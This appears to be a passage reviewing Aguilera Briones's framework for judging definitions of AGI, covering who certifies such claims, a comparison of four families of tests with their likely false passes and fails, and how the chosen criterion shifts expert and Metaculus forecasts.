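Aguilera Briones chose the examples, wrote the rules and did all the scoring alone. Aguilera Briones acknowledges this and says that other people still need to test whether they would give the same ratings. They might well give different ones. For instance, Hendrycks and colleagues' battery gets a "high" for testability, but a second scorer could reasonably rate it "partial" because two graders can give the same system different totals.

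The lowest ratings in the table also went to a definition that nobody had proposed. Aguilera Briones assembled it from common arguments, and it is easier to criticize than the best published version. For example, Chen and colleagues state plainly that general intelligence does not require autonomy. Under the framework's rule, a clear statement like that should score "high", but the assembled definition scored "low".

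### Who writes the definition and who certifies the result

DAF-AGI also includes questions about who wrote a definition, who gains from the result of applying it, who decides whether a system has met it, whether outsiders can check or appeal that decision, and who may change the definition. Aguilera Briones records the answers without converting them to a score.

The September claims do badly on these questions. Huang's company sells the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra, and OpenAI sells access to the model. Neither man named a definition, so outsiders had nothing to check. The ARC-AGI tests do better because a non-profit publishes the rules, runs the evaluations and explains its revisions, though it also controls both the tasks and the changes to them. The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft for a time assigned an outside panel to verify AGI, but the public could not inspect the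 whole agreement or appeal.

Aguilera Briones is most concerned about countries that have little part in writing these definitions. The 19 countries in the Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index produce about 6.6% of the world's economic output but receive about 1.12% of global investment in AI. If their governments write a foreign laboratory's threshold into law, the laboratory could later change what the threshold means. Aguilera Briones recommends that such countries develop the expertise to examine an imported definition, dispute it and refuse a revision, but does not suggest that each country write its own. The author discloses a professional interest in this advice, which continues earlier research by the author on national control over algorithms.

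The paper also argues that the power to say "we have arrived" can move company valuations. Huang's announcement is a partial counterexample because the market did not react, according to Roytburg (2026) in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. A declaration may have little effect until a contract or a law attaches consequences to it.

### The four families compared

The table compares the four main families of test. A false pass is a pass by a system without general intelligence, and a false fail is a failure by a system that has it.

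| Family | What it measures | Latest evidence | Likely false pass | Likely false fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive batteries | separate abilities, compared with a human standard | GPT-5: 57% (2025) | a system that trained on close copies of the tests | a system that remembers by saving notes, if the testers turn off its tools |
| Work tests | work that a client or employer would accept | freelance projects: Astra 20.8%, Claude Fable 5.2 41.3% | a system with separate training for each occupation | a capable generalist with no professional training |
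| Causal common sense | judgements about what an action would change | GPT-5.5: 94.7% on CLadder, 50.3% on CounterBench | a system that learned the format of the questions | a system that misreads a picture or an unusual wording |
| Learning speed | actions needed to master a new game | Astra on ARC-AGI-3: 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness | a system that practised on many similar games | a system that loses its reasoning after every move |

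The latest evidence in that column comes from different models, so it can't be used to judge a single system. GPT-5 comes closest to having results in several families. It scored 57% on the cognitive battery, completed 1.7% of the freelance projects and solved roughly 10–18% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. These percentages measure different things, but none is close to a pass, so GPT-5 did not qualify as an AGI under any of the three families.

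The criteria no longer agreed when applied to Astra. It matched people at learning new games under favourable conditions, but a client would have rejected about four in five of its freelance projects. Both results can be accurate, because learning the rules of a small game in a few minutes and producing a consistent 3D model of a house are different tasks, and a system can become good at one before the other.

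Three of the four false passes happen when a model is trained on material that closely resembles the test. A developer who collected every public puzzle, exam and causal question could raise a model's scores in three families at once without making it much better at anything else. Good results in all three would then be weaker evidence than they seem. The false fails have more varied causes, so testers would need a different remedy for each.

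### How the criterion changes the forecast

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive also depend on what counts as AGI. Aguilera Briones cites survey results in which experts gave a median estimate of 2047 for when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The estimated date for a 50% chance of full automation of labour was 2116.

| Condition | Forecast |
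|---|---|
| machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 10% chance by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| full automation of labour | 50% chance by 2116 |
| AI does at least eight of Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks by the end of 2027 | 17% chance |
| more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements happen before 2030 | 96% chance |

The 69-year gap between the first two dates came from a small change in the description and is hard to justify logically. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task more cheaply than people could also do every occupation. The experts may have been thinking of how slowly employers and governments would adopt the machines, or reacting to the word "labour".

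The last two rows come from *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, a page on the public forecasting site Metaculus, as it stood in January 2025. They are too old to serve as current predictions, and the bet question had only 54 forecasters. The rows still show how strongly a threshold and a deadline affect the answer, because forecasters on the same site could be nearly certain of one outcome and doubt the other without contradiction.

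Brundage's terms imply that he was much more confident of winning than the forecasters were. If he valued a dollar to either charity equally, risking $20,000 to win $2,000 would make sense only if he thought his chance of winning was above about 91%. The forecasters gave him 17%. The disagreement is unusually easy to settle because both men agreed on the tasks, the passing standard and the judges before anyone knew the result.
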